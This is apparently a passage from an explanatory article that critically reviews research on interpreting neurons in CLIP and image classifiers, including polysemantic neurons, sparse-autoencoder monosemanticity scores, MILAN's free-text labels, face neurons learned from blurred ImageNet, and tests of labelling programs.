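A neuron can affect the output by several routes. Its direct contribution to the summary vector is almost the same for every picture, so it reveals little. Ablation captures all the routes together, but other neurons often make up for the missing one. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore isolated the route that runs through the attention heads of later layers:

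1. On each patch, the neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation there.
2. Each later attention head gives the patch a weight, transforms the vector in a fixed way and copies the result into the summary vector.
3. A final table of weights converts the summary vector into the form that CLIP compares with captions.

The second-order effect is the total of these contributions:

effect = sum over patches and later heads of (activation × attention weight) × (fixed vector for that neuron and head)

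Only the numbers in the first bracket depend on the picture. Suppose a neuron is active on just one patch, and two later heads have the fixed vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2). If the activation is 4 and the heads' attention weights are 0.5 and 0.25, the effect is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.8, 0.2) = (2.8, 0.2). For another picture, with an activation of 2 and weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the effect is (1.8, 0.2), which is smaller but points in almost the same direction.

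The real effects behaved similarly. When the researchers replaced each neuron's effect with its closest match along a single direction, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet barely fell, even though in layer 9 of the model's 12 layers the direction accounted for only 48% of the variation in the effects. The remaining variation seems to matter little for classifying ImageNet photographs, but it might matter for other tasks.

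Each neuron's effect was also important for fewer than 2% of the images. For the rest, the researchers could replace the effect with its average without changing the accuracy much. ImageNet has 1,000 categories of about equal size, so 2% of its images is enough for twenty complete categories. A neuron that is important for so few images can therefore still respond to several unrelated things, such as dogs, boats and violins.

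### Yachts and cabriolets

A neuron's direction lies in the space that CLIP uses for both images and captions, so it can be compared with words. For each neuron, a program searched the 30,000 most common English words for a small set whose text vectors, each multiplied by a positive or negative weight, add up to roughly the neuron's direction. It picked the best match first, then repeatedly added the word that best accounted for the remainder. With 128 words per neuron, the approximation came close to CLIP's original accuracy.

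The leading words for one neuron in layer 9 were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which all fit a winter theme. For another neuron, they were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet" (a car with a folding roof), and the pictures on which it had the largest effect showed both cars and boats. Gandelsman and colleagues cite it as an example of a polysemantic neuron.

The neuron may be less mixed than the single words suggest. When the researchers replaced those words with image descriptions written by a language model, three of the four best matches described a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a celebrity endorsing a brand. Together with the yacht and the cabriolet, these could all belong to a theme of luxury. The fourth description, about the neck folds of a bullmastiff, does not fit. The researchers also note that the top 50 images include subjects that the four descriptions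 don't cover.

The number of words can exceed the number of concepts, because some words may be near-synonyms and others may only correct small errors in the approximation. The program will also build a direction with one clear meaning from several words if no word in the list expresses that meaning. The paper doesn't report how many neurons are polysemantic, so its results can't be compared directly with the 18% from 2021.

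### Pictures of dogs that CLIP mistakes for deer

If neurons mix concepts, adding the right unrelated objects to a picture should mislead CLIP. To make it mistake dogs for deer, Gandelsman and colleagues chose the 100 neurons whose directions were most relevant to distinguishing the two words. They then took the 25 words with the most influence through these neurons, leaving out synonyms of "deer". A language model wrote descriptions that combined these words with "dog", and an image generator turned the descriptions into pictures. The researchers removed by hand any pictures that contained a deer or lacked a dog.

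The table shows how many pictures out of 100 misled CLIP when it had to choose between the two categories, averaged over three runs. The comparisons used words from random neurons, words derived from the effects of ablating the neurons, and words that CLIP's text encoder places closest to the difference between the two categories.

| Picture of → mistaken for | Second-order effects | Random neurons | Ablation effects | Closest words |
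|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog → deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| bird → frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The last column is the most useful comparison because it shows how well the attack works without information about neurons. Using the neurons clearly helped for dogs and deer. The advantage is doubtful for birds and frogs because the results varied by several pictures from run to run. The rate of 22.7 is far above the other four.

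The experiment is good evidence that the words describe something CLIP uses, but weaker evidence that single neurons respond to more than one thing. Each attack combined words from 100 neurons, and the researchers did not report switching off a neuron to see whether CLIP recognised the dog again.

### The design of the 2021 models

The neurons that OpenAI described are in RN50x4, a convolutional network, and this method needs changes to work on networks of that kind. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) adapted it to two larger convolutional CLIP models, RN50x16 and RN50x64, but did not test RN50x4.

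In these models, the single attention step after the last convolutional layer has several heads, and each head gives every location in the picture a weight. The output is therefore a sum of contributions, one from each pair of neuron and head. This sum is more exact than the approximation behind OpenAI's emotion equations, which treated all locations alike.

Bu and Gandelsman replaced the contributions with approximations and measured CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet.

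| Approximation | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| one direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| four directions per neuron | 70.0% | not reported |
| one direction per neuron–head pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |

The perfect result for pairs follows from the network's design. A pair's contribution is always a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the picture, so one direction is always enough. The loss of 3.8 percentage points for whole neurons in RN50x16 is more informative, because it shows that the same neuron can push the output in somewhat different directions, depending on which heads pass on its activity.

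A neuron can have several directions but respond to only one concept. For example, a neuron that responds only to butterflies could affect the output differently through different heads. A single direction can also mix concepts, such as yachts and cabriolets. Bu and Gandelsman found that many neuron-head pairs were still polysemantic. They also compared how similar the top ten images were for each neuron and each pair, and found closely matching images for far more pairs than neurons. But a higher raw count is expected, because RN50x16 has 48 heads and therefore 48 times as many pairs as neurons.

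Some neuron-head pairs seem to isolate part of what a neuron responds to. One neuron's top images show butterflies, while the top images for its pairing with head 21 show clothes with butterflies on them. The researchers looked for such cases in six neurons, drawn at random from thirty whose directions matched an English word fairly well, and found several in each. A language model suggested candidates, which the researchers then inspected.

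The program's words were often less helpful than the images. For the butterfly-clothing pair, the three leading words were "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies", and nothing in the list referred to clothes. Another neuron's top images show network routers, but its leading words were "kobe", "alfa" (also negative) and "redmond". The word "routers" appeared only when the researchers paired the neuron with a particular head. Someone who saw only the words would probably have called this neuron uninterpretable.

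*DUNE* (2026) separates a neuron's concepts by collecting the image regions that activate the neuron most, so that a dog in one picture and a violin in another can form separate groups. This may work better than comparing whole pictures, which might contain both a dog and a violin.

### Are sparse-autoencoder features less mixed than neurons?

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate concepts that share neurons. How well they do so in CLIP depends heavily on the measure.

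Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, defined a monosemanticity score, which should be high if a unit responds to only one concept. For every pair of pictures, another image model (DINOv2) estimates how similar they are. The score is the average similarity, with more weight for pairs in which both pictures activate the unit strongly:

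score = Σ (aₙ × aₘ × sₙₘ) ÷ Σ (aₙ × aₘ)

Here aₙ and aₘ are the unit's activations for pictures n and m, rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of the two pictures.

In a user study with 1,000 questions, 71 people compared two sets of pictures and chose the one more focused on a single concept. Their majority answers agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6%, not much better than guessing, when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and it rose to 100% for the largest differences.

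In each of the five places that Pach and colleagues tested in a CLIP model, the best original unit scored 0.01. The best autoencoder feature scored at least 0.57, even when the autoencoder had no more features than the layer had units, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many.

Much of this gap may come from the formula. Suppose ten of 1,000 pictures show parrots, and the similarity is 0.9 between any two parrot pictures and 0 for every other pair. A feature with an activation of 1 for parrots and 0 for everything else scores 0.9. A unit with an activation of 1 for parrots, 0 for one other picture and 0.5 for the rest has the same ten top images but scores about 0.0003, because pairs that include a half-active picture far outnumber the parrot pairs.

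The original units in this study can take positive or negative values, so an average picture probably falls near the middle of the rescaled range. The units' scores would then be close to zero whatever their top images showed. Sparse features avoid this problem because they are inactive for most pictures. Some original units do have mixed top images, and Pach and colleagues show one that responds to both mobile phones and rulers, but the score exaggerates the contrast between the original units and the sparse features.

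The choice of image model also affects the score. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports that a model that gives most pictures similar vectors inflates the score, because even unrelated pictures then appear alike.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, looked only at each unit's strongest examples and calculated how much more similar its top images are to one another than random images are. For the output of a CLIP model, the average was 0.113 without an autoencoder and 0.120 with one. For captions, it fell from 0.451 without an autoencoder to 0.244 with one. This suggests that an autoencoder won't always make the top examples much more consistent. It doesn't directly contradict Pach and colleagues, because Yan, Cui and colleagues used a smaller model and trained their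 autoencoder on images and captions together.

### Steering neurons and features

Another way to compare units is to activate them artificially. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, set one feature at a time to a very high value and measured how this changed the probabilities that CLIP assigned to 5,000 words. A feature's steerability is the sum of the squared changes, averaged over images. If all the probability moves evenly onto n words that had almost none before, the score is about 1/n. The researchers called a feature steerable if it scored above 0.1, which roughly means that it shifts probability onto fewer than ten words.

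In the deeper layers, 10 to 15% of the features were steerable, as were a similar proportion of the original neurons. In one sample of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 passed the threshold. About 100 of these moved all the probability onto a single word, such as "dragon".

Joseph and colleagues report that features gave access to more than ten times as many concepts as neurons. In the last layer, a quarter of the features (about 12,000) reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of the neurons (192) reached about 50. The advantage of features here comes from their number, since there were 64 times as many features as neurons. On average, each neuron reached more words than each feature did (0.26, compared with 0.05).

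The researchers acknowledge that a steerable feature can also be polysemantic. A feature that favours "carrot" and "organization" equally would score about 0.5. Again, a person has to judge whether the words belong together. Joseph and colleagues describe one feature as strongly coherent, although its ten leading words include "rings" and "mouse" as well as "sand", "desert" and "beach".

Their ablation results are better evidence that features separate concepts. In a collection of celebrity photographs, CLIP recognised gender less well for some combinations of gender and hair colour. The researchers switched off features or neurons that were more active for blond hair. Accuracy for the worst-affected group rose from 77.8% to as much as 81.1% when they switched off features, but to at most 78.9% when they switched off neurons, presumably because switching off a neuron also removes information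 unrelated to hair.

### What this means for the labels from 2021

These studies examined different kinds of units, and only one of the later ones looked at the layer in which OpenAI found its neurons.

| Study | CLIP model | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | mainly RN50x4 (convolutional) | neurons in the last convolutional layer |
| Bu and Gandelsman | RN50x16 and RN50x64 (convolutional) | the same kind of neuron, alone and paired with heads |
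| Gandelsman and colleagues | mainly ViT-B/32 (transformer) | neurons inside the layers, mostly layers 8 to 10 |
| Joseph and colleagues | ViT-B/32 (transformer) | entries of the vectors passed between layers |
| Pach and colleagues | ViT-L/14 (transformer) | entries of the summary vector and of the output |
| Yan and colleagues | ViT-B/32 (transformer) | entries of the output |

The transformer results make it more plausible that single units in CLIP often mix concepts, but they can't be used to correct the 18% figure for RN50x4. RN50x4's neurons also output zero instead of negative values, so their monosemanticity scores would probably not be so uniformly low.

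The 18% figure also doesn't give the chance that a particular published label is incomplete. OpenAI's researchers chose the person, region and emotion neurons they described because they were interesting, and clear neurons are more likely to attract attention than confusing ones. The Trump, Ghana and "mental illness" neurons are the least likely to have an overlooked second subject, because the team sorted hundreds of pictures for each across its whole range of activation, though they could still have missed a rare one. For most of the other neurons, the published evidence is mainly the images that activated them most strongly.

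The Philip neuron's original label would still be true if the neuron also responded to a second subject, because it does respond to Philadelphia. But its activity would be much less informative, since a high value could also be a response to the Philippines. A second subject would also complicate any ablation test, because switching the neuron off would remove its response to both.

Bu and Gandelsman's results show that different heads can pass on different aspects of a neuron, so a single label may not describe everything the neuron contributes to the output, even if it has one clear theme. For example, one head might use the Spider-Man neuron mainly for spiders and another mainly for superheroes. Their method should work on RN50x4, which has the same design, but they have not published results for the Spider-Man neuron or any of the other neurons from 2021.

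## What did MILAN find in image classifiers, and has it held up?

MILAN, the program that automated free-text labelling in 2022, helped its developers discover that image classifiers trained on photographs with blurred faces had neurons that respond to human faces. Experiments on other networks make this finding plausible. The developers also suggested that some of these neurons respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces, but the evidence is a few small sets of pictures. No one seems to have published a retest of the face neurons or of MILAN's other well-known findings.

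### How MILAN chooses a label

For each neuron, MILAN takes the fifteen images that activate it most and highlights the regions where the activation is in the neuron's top 1%. A captioning model then describes what the highlighted regions have in common.

According to *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, the captioning model learned from about 60,000 human descriptions of 20,000 neurons. The neurons came from seven networks, including image classifiers, image generators and a network trained without category labels. For each neuron, three paid workers each wrote a one-sentence description, which took about 30 seconds. They were told that the regions might show several different things, so they could record a second subject if they noticed one.

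People often describe pictures correctly but too generally. For example, the human description of one neuron was "text", although the neuron responds specifically to text on screens. MILAN therefore doesn't simply choose the description that a person would be most likely to write. It gives each candidate a score:

score = log p(d|E) − λ log p(d)

Here d is the description and E is the set of highlighted regions. p(d|E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions with d. p(d) is the probability that a person would use d regardless of the neuron, and a separate language model estimates it from the human descriptions. Subtracting log p(d) favours unusual descriptions, and λ controls how strongly.

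This invented example has three candidate descriptions for the same neuron. The last three columns give each description's score at different values of λ, using natural logarithms.

| Description | Probability for these regions | Probability for any neuron | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.1 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −1.70 | 0.69 |
| grass around animals | 0.06 | 0.0001 | −2.81 | −0.97 | 6.40 |
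| animals grass flank | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | −6.91 | −3.68 | 9.21 |

The generic description scores highest when λ = 0, but the garbled one does when λ = 1, because hardly anyone would write it about any neuron. Hernandez and colleagues found that the full second term tended to produce clumsy phrases, so they set λ to 0.2 and scored only the 50 or so candidates with the highest probability under the captioning model.

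MILAN gives unusual descriptions a higher score, but it doesn't test whether a description also fits pictures that don't activate the neuron. The score therefore can't show whether a neuron responds to dentists or to white coats.

MILAN's vocabulary is also limited by what the workers wrote, which included about 4,600 different words. In tests on neurons left out of its training, MILAN used about 1,000. Its labels averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the workers'. MILAN can combine words in new ways, but it would probably have labelled CLIP's Trump neuron something like "people".

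### Brass instruments labelled as noodles

Hernandez and colleagues report several kinds of mistakes in MILAN's labels. It labelled a neuron for brass instruments "noodle dishes", and in another case it labelled brass instruments as flutes. Some labels, such as "similar color patterns", are too vague to be useful. MILAN also sometimes describes the surroundings of the highlighted regions rather than the regions themselves. A mistake like "noodle dishes" is obvious from the pictures, but a label for the surroundings is harder to catch because the pictures do show what it names.

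The MILAN paper scored how closely the labels resembled human descriptions, using a language model to compare the two texts, but did not report how many labels were wrong. On four networks left out of its training, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, and Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25. People's descriptions of the same neuron also differed a lot, with an average agreement of only 0.17 to 0.27. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) later found that giving every neuron the label "depictions" would have matched the human descriptions better than any real labelling method.

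That makes the comparison weak evidence for any particular label, and Hernandez and colleagues call it a sanity check. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced a competing method, describes MILAN's labels as sometimes very accurate but often too generic or wrong. A surprising MILAN label is therefore best treated as a suggestion until someone has checked it.

### Face neurons in networks trained on blurred faces

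Only three of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are for people, but many photographs in the other categories show people. For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), Yang, Yau and colleagues used a face detector and paid workers to find 562,626 faces, which appeared in 17% of the images. They blurred the faces to protect people's privacy. Networks trained on the blurred images lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average.

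Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to label some of the neurons in 12 of these networks, and the corresponding neurons in networks trained on ordinary ImageNet. They selected every neuron whose label contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth", then inspected each one by hand, using top-activating images with no faces blurred. They counted 213 neurons selective for human faces in the ordinary networks (about 18 per network) and 142 in the networks trained on blurred faces (about 12 per network).

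Both counts are rough. A face neuron that MILAN had labelled "people" would not have been a candidate. The researchers don't say how many candidates they rejected, or whether they knew which network each neuron came from when they inspected it. The ordinary networks also came from a standard software library, so they may have been trained slightly differently. Yang and colleagues had trained networks on the original photographs with the same settings as on the blurred ones, and those would have been a fairer comparison.

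These problems make it hard to say how much blurring reduced the number of face neurons. They cast less doubt on whether the blurred networks have face neurons at all, since dozens would remain even if half of the 142 were mistakes.

### How could a network learn about faces from blurred photographs?

The networks trained on blurred photographs saw some human faces, because the blurring missed a few. Hernandez's statement in MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems* that "These models have never seen a human face before" is therefore not quite true. Yang and colleagues had two students check 1,000 images from 20 categories that were likely to contain errors, and the students found 19 faces that both the detector and the workers had missed. At that rate, the full set of 1.43 million images would contain about 27,000 missed faces. Yang and colleagues expect the real rate to be much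 lower, but even a tenth of it would leave 2,700 faces, about as many as the training photographs in two ImageNet categories.

Blurring also leaves some information about the face. The program blurs each picture with a radius of one tenth of the diagonal of its largest face box, which probably preserves skin colour and the rough pattern of light and dark. Yang and colleagues trained other networks on photographs in which a flat grey rectangle covered each face, and running MILAN on those networks would have been a stricter test.

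The boxes had to cover the mouth, nose, eyes, forehead and cheeks, but not the hair. A network could therefore learn to recognise heads from hair, hats, necks and shoulders. A neuron that responds to heads would be strongly active for ordinary portraits, and its top images would look just like those of a face neuron.

Animal faces are another possible source. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and the workers removed most of the boxes that the detector had wrongly placed on animals. In 50 pictures of gorillas, only seven of the detector's 32 mistaken boxes remained, so the networks trained on plenty of unblurred gorilla faces. A neuron that formed in response to apes or dogs might respond to people too.

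An experiment with a stricter dataset suggests that a network can learn to respond to faces without training on missed or blurred ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed whole images from ImageNet if either of two people saw a human or ape face in them, or a cartoon or artwork with a face. They trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, on the remaining 662,619 images. Two channels in its last convolutional layer still responded more strongly to faces than to any of 204 kinds of object. The ordinary AlexNet had four such channels. Five more networks trained without faces each had one or two.

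The channels in the network trained without faces were much less specific to faces, though. On average, they responded 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the next-best category, compared with 3.63 times in the ordinary network. They also responded about equally to upright and upside-down faces, whereas the ordinary network's face channels responded more strongly to upright ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that a network can build a rough face detector from features it has learned for other objects. The training images still included dogs and most other animals, so animal faces could have contributed.

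Some preference for faces can exist even before training. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and tested the 43,264 units in its last convolutional layer, counting each location separately. On average, about 250 units responded significantly more to faces than to other objects. These units responded less to scrambled faces, so they were not just detecting eyes or patches of skin.

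Together, these experiments make it likely that MILAN's face neurons do respond to faces, but they also make the finding less surprising and leave open whether "face" is too narrow a label. Measuring how much more strongly the 142 neurons respond to faces than to their next-best category would show whether they are closer to Xu's weak detectors or to an ordinary network's. Comparing their responses to the same photographs with and without the faces blurred would show how much they depend on the face itself and how much on the rest of the head.

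After further training on 5,000 headshots, Yang and colleagues' networks that had first learned from blurred photographs could recognise features such as smiles and glasses about as well as those that had learned from unblurred ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned about faces only during the further training. Given what MILAN found, another possible explanation is that some useful face neurons were already there. Yang and colleagues' results don't show which explanation is right.

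### Do some of these neurons prefer women or Asian people?

Hernandez and colleagues report that several face neurons in the blurred networks "appear to selectively identify" female or Asian faces, and they show one example of each. MILAN labelled the two neurons "Faces of people" and "Human faces", so it did not detect these preferences. The researchers saw them in the top-activating images, and they add that neither neuron responds only to the group in question.

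They did not measure either preference on new photographs. People who inspect the top images of 142 neurons will see some striking sets by chance. Suppose that half of the faces in a collection belong to women and that each neuron's top fifteen faces are a random sample. The chance of at least twelve women among the fifteen would be 1.8%, so we would expect two or three such sets among 142 neurons.

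Hair could also explain a real preference for women, because the blurring left it visible. A neuron that responds to long hair around a head would have many women among its top images, but it would also respond to men with long hair and not to women with short hair. Synthetic faces like those that Hausladen, Knott and colleagues used with CLIP could distinguish a response to hair from a response to women, if the men and women had the same hair.

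The researchers later described this finding more cautiously. The abstract of the first version of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, from January 2022, mentions neurons sensitive to "protected categories like race and gender". The same words appear in the abstract of Hernandez's MIT thesis from February. The paper's April revision mentions only neurons sensitive to "human faces", without explaining the change. The new wording fits the evidence better. It also no longer implies that the blurring was meant to hide race and gender, since Yang and colleagues had done it for privacy.

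The main text of the revision still makes a stronger claim than its abstract. It concludes that blurring does not stop networks from extracting "highly specific features for these attributes", which two sets of pictures cannot establish. The preference is still a hypothesis, as Hernandez presented it in the interview with MIT News.

### Deleting text neurons

MILAN's developers have better evidence for a group of text neurons, because they tested what happened when they switched some of them off. They built a dataset that imitates the typographic attacks on CLIP. It had ten ImageNet categories with 1,000 training photographs each, and half had the correct category name written in the top-left corner. A network trained on these photographs can use the writing as a shortcut. In the test photographs, the written name was chosen at random, so it was usually wrong.

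The researchers trained a new ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on this data. MILAN's labels for 300 of the 1,024 neurons they examined contained "text", "word" or "letter". They removed each of the 300 on its own and measured how much accuracy fell on validation photographs. These had the same mixture as the training data, with the correct name written on some photographs and no writing on the rest. They then removed the text neurons cumulatively, starting with those whose individual removal had reduced accuracy least.

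| Test photographs | Neurons deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no writing | none | 69.9% |
| misleading writing | none | 58.8% |
| misleading writing | 13 text neurons | 63.7% |
| misleading writing | 8 text neurons | 61.9% |

Deleting 13 neurons recovered 4.9 of the 11.1 percentage points of accuracy lost to the misleading names. However, the researchers chose 13 by looking at results on the misleading photographs, and somebody repairing a real network might not have such photographs. When they used only the validation photographs to choose the number, they deleted eight neurons and gained 3.1 points.

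For comparison, they ranked all the neurons the same way, regardless of their labels, and deleted those that mattered least. This improved accuracy by less than one point. The labels therefore helped find neurons through which the misleading names affected the network's answers.

The gain came from only 13 neurons, so it doesn't confirm all 300 labels. Hernandez and colleagues don't report checking how many of the other neurons respond to text. They do show one neuron labelled "words and letters" that responds specifically to the written names of the airliner and truck categories, so its label is right but too broad.

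### A planted feature is easier to find

The researchers had themselves added the writing to the training photographs, so they knew that the network would probably use it, which words to look for in the labels, and how to build a test that would show an improvement. An auditor looking for an unexpected feature would know none of this. The experiment shows that MILAN can help locate a known problem, but not that someone reading its labels would notice an unknown one.

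In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three other kinds of explanation on networks they had trained to rely on planted features: highlighting the important parts of an image, measuring the influence of chosen concepts, and finding the training examples that mattered most. These methods were ineffective when the user did not know about the planted feature, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

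*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a statistical measure and got a more hopeful result, finding that such explanations contain a significant amount of information about unknown features. The two results are compatible, since people can overlook a clue that an explanation contains.

Neither study tested MILAN. Free-text labels could have an advantage, because an auditor would probably become suspicious on seeing that nearly a third of a network's labels mentioned writing. But that is an unusually obvious case. A fair test would give the labels to people who had not been told what was wrong with the network, and would include some networks with nothing wrong.

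The face neurons are closer to a real discovery, since nobody had put them into the networks on purpose. MILAN's free-text descriptions let the researchers look for these neurons without annotated pictures, but they did so by searching for "face" and related words, so they already had the concept in mind.

### Grass around animals

"Grass around animals" is a better example of a label that nobody would have put on a list. It belongs to a neuron in a scene classifier. According to Hernandez and colleagues, the neuron is active on patches of grass near animals, but not on other grass. A label like this describes a relation between two things, which a method that assigns one concept from a list can't express.

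The published evidence is a handful of example pictures, without a count of how often the neuron responds to grass with and without animals. MILAN also sometimes describes the surroundings of the highlighted region, and it could have done so here, though the researchers' description of the neuron makes this less likely.

A correlated feature is harder to rule out. Wild animals and livestock tend to stand on pasture or savannah, where the grass looks different from a mown lawn. A neuron that responds to the texture of rough grass would be active around cows and inactive on a football pitch, as we would expect if the label were correct. Erasing the animals with an image generator, as Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues did with volcanoes and steam trains, would help to tell the two explanations apart. If the activation stays high, the animals aren't necessary to activate the neuron.

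### Dog faces and cupcakes

Another of the paper's best-known neurons responds to dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's label for it left out the cupcakes. The fuller description presumably comes from people who looked at the pictures. Hernandez and colleagues describe the two subjects as perceptually similar, so the neuron may respond to a single visual pattern, such as dark spots on a round, light-coloured shape. Feature visualisation could help test this, since it settled the same question for InceptionV1's neuron for cats and cars.

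Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether neurons whose labels mix words dissimilar in meaning matter to a network. They labelled the neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, then switched them off in steps of 2%, starting with those whose labels contained the most dissimilar words. Accuracy fell much less than when they switched off neurons in random order. When they started with neurons whose labels had the most adjectives or prepositions, accuracy fell faster than with random order.

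The researchers conclude that neurons for dissimilar concepts seem to be less important. But the difference may come from the neurons' position in the network rather than the wording of their labels. Labels with adjectives were most common in the early layers, and labels with dissimilar words were most common in the late ones. Of this network's 1,024 labelled neurons, 64 are in the first layer and 512 are in the last group of layers. One step removes about 20 neurons, which would be nearly a third of the first layer but only 4% of the last group. Removing early neurons could therefore do more damage regardless of their labels. Comparing neurons within the same layer would avoid this problem, but the researchers report only random removal as a control.

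MILAN's mistakes also affect the ranking. For example, the neuron for dog faces and cupcakes would not count as mixed if its label mentioned only dogs.

MILAN labelled one neuron "animals, vehicles, and vases". The neuron has strong connections to the output categories "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". To show that such a neuron can mislead the network, the researchers pasted objects that activate it into three photographs. When they pasted in a military vehicle, the network classified the photograph as "amphibian", which they describe as an animal category unrelated to the vehicle.

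However, ImageNet's "amphibian" category consists of amphibious vehicles, while frogs and newts have their own categories. The network had mistaken one kind of vehicle for another, so a neuron that responded only to vehicles could have caused the same error.

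## Do the labels predict how neurons respond to new images?

How well a label predicts a neuron's response to new images depends heavily on the program that produced it. When researchers generated pictures from labels, the pictures based on labels from two programs, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, usually activated the neuron strongly. Labels from MILAN and another program, FALCON, often did little better than random ones. Even the best labels explain only a small part of a neuron's activity across a large collection of images. A program can also produce a different label for the same neuron if it is given different images to work from.

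### Drawing what the label describes

Many free-text labels have no ready-made collection of test photographs. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, get around this by generating the pictures. For each label, an image generator draws 50 pictures from a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label. The network then processes these pictures and a large set of ordinary photographs, and two scores compare the neuron's activations:

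AUC = pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more ÷ all pairs of one generated and one ordinary picture

mean difference = (average activation for generated pictures − average for ordinary pictures) ÷ standard deviation for ordinary pictures

Suppose a neuron's activations are 3 and 4 for two generated pictures and 0, 1, 2 and 5 for four ordinary ones. The generated picture has the higher activation in six of the eight pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The averages are 3.5 and 2, and dividing the gap between them by the ordinary pictures' standard deviation, 2.16, gives a mean difference of 0.69. A label unrelated to the neuron should get an AUC of about 0.5 and a mean difference of about 0.

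The researchers checked this on output neurons, each of which stands for a known category such as "coffee mug". In four image classifiers, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while random labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49.

### How four labelling programs scored

Kopf and colleagues then tested neurons inside networks, where nobody knows the correct label. MILAN writes a caption for the images that activate a neuron most. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to compare a collection of images with every entry in a word list, and picks the entry that best matches the images that activate the neuron. The list for this test contained the 20,000 most common English words and the names of the dataset's categories. INVERT considers the concepts that people have annotated in a dataset, and picks the one whose images the neuron best separates from the rest.

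The table gives the average AUC for 50 random neurons in a late layer of each network, with the mean difference in brackets.

| Network | Training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.61 (0.69) | 0.93 (3.85) | 0.93 (3.23) |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.44 (−0.08) | 0.95 (4.98) | 0.96 (4.62) |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 (0.12) | 0.78 (1.29) | 0.89 (1.67) |
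| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59 (0.37) | 0.95 (4.59) | 0.73 (2.70) |
| DenseNet161 | Places365 (scenes) | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.82 (2.52) | 0.85 (2.21) |
| ResNet50 | Places365 (scenes) | 0.65 (1.11) | 0.92 (3.73) | 0.94 (3.54) |

INVERT has an advantage here because it chooses the label with the highest AUC on its own images, and Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour it. CLIP-Dissect's word list and INVERT's annotations also included the category names. Late neurons in a classifier help to separate those categories, so a program that can choose their names has an advantage over one that has to write a caption.

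Kopf and colleagues tested FALCON only in ResNet18. FALCON crops the active regions out of a neuron's top-activating images and uses CLIP to find the best-matching captions in a huge collection from the web. It then drops any concepts that also match images on which the neuron is barely active. Its average AUC was about 0.5. However, FALCON normally leaves most neurons unlabelled. Only 27 neurons in the three layers where it can work met its criteria for being explainable, and the researchers switched off those criteria to get labels for random neurons. They also ran the test on the 27, and FALCON still scored lower than CLIP-Dissect and INVERT.

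All four programs tended to score lower in earlier layers, where neurons respond to things like edges and textures. The programs often gave these neurons labels for whole objects.

### Are generated pictures a fair test?

MILAN's low score may be partly due to the image generator. MILAN often writes labels such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or even "nothing", which no generator can reliably turn into pictures. Kopf and colleagues say this probably contributed a lot to the result, but they also argue that a good label should be easy to understand.

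Another test, without generated pictures, suggests that the generator isn't the whole explanation. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation*, Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate how well each label fits each photograph in an ImageNet collection, then correlated these estimates with the neuron's activations. For a late layer of ResNet-50, MILAN's average correlation was 0.09, the lowest of the eight methods compared. Network Dissection scored 0.12 and CLIP-Dissect 0.19. MILAN's labels had resembled people's descriptions more closely than Network Dissection's did, but here they predicted the neurons' activity less well. However, SigLIP, like the generator, has difficulty with labels such as "similar patterns".

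Generated pictures have other weaknesses. The generator may never have learned the concept, or it may add a correlated feature, such as the dentist's white coat, and give a wrong label an excellent score. Prompt wording also matters, since prompts for close-ups produced the most realistic pictures of objects but a plain "photo of" worked better for scenes. Networks also responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures than to real photographs of the same category, although this difference was small compared with the gap between correct and random labels.

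### What the scores mean for MILAN's finds

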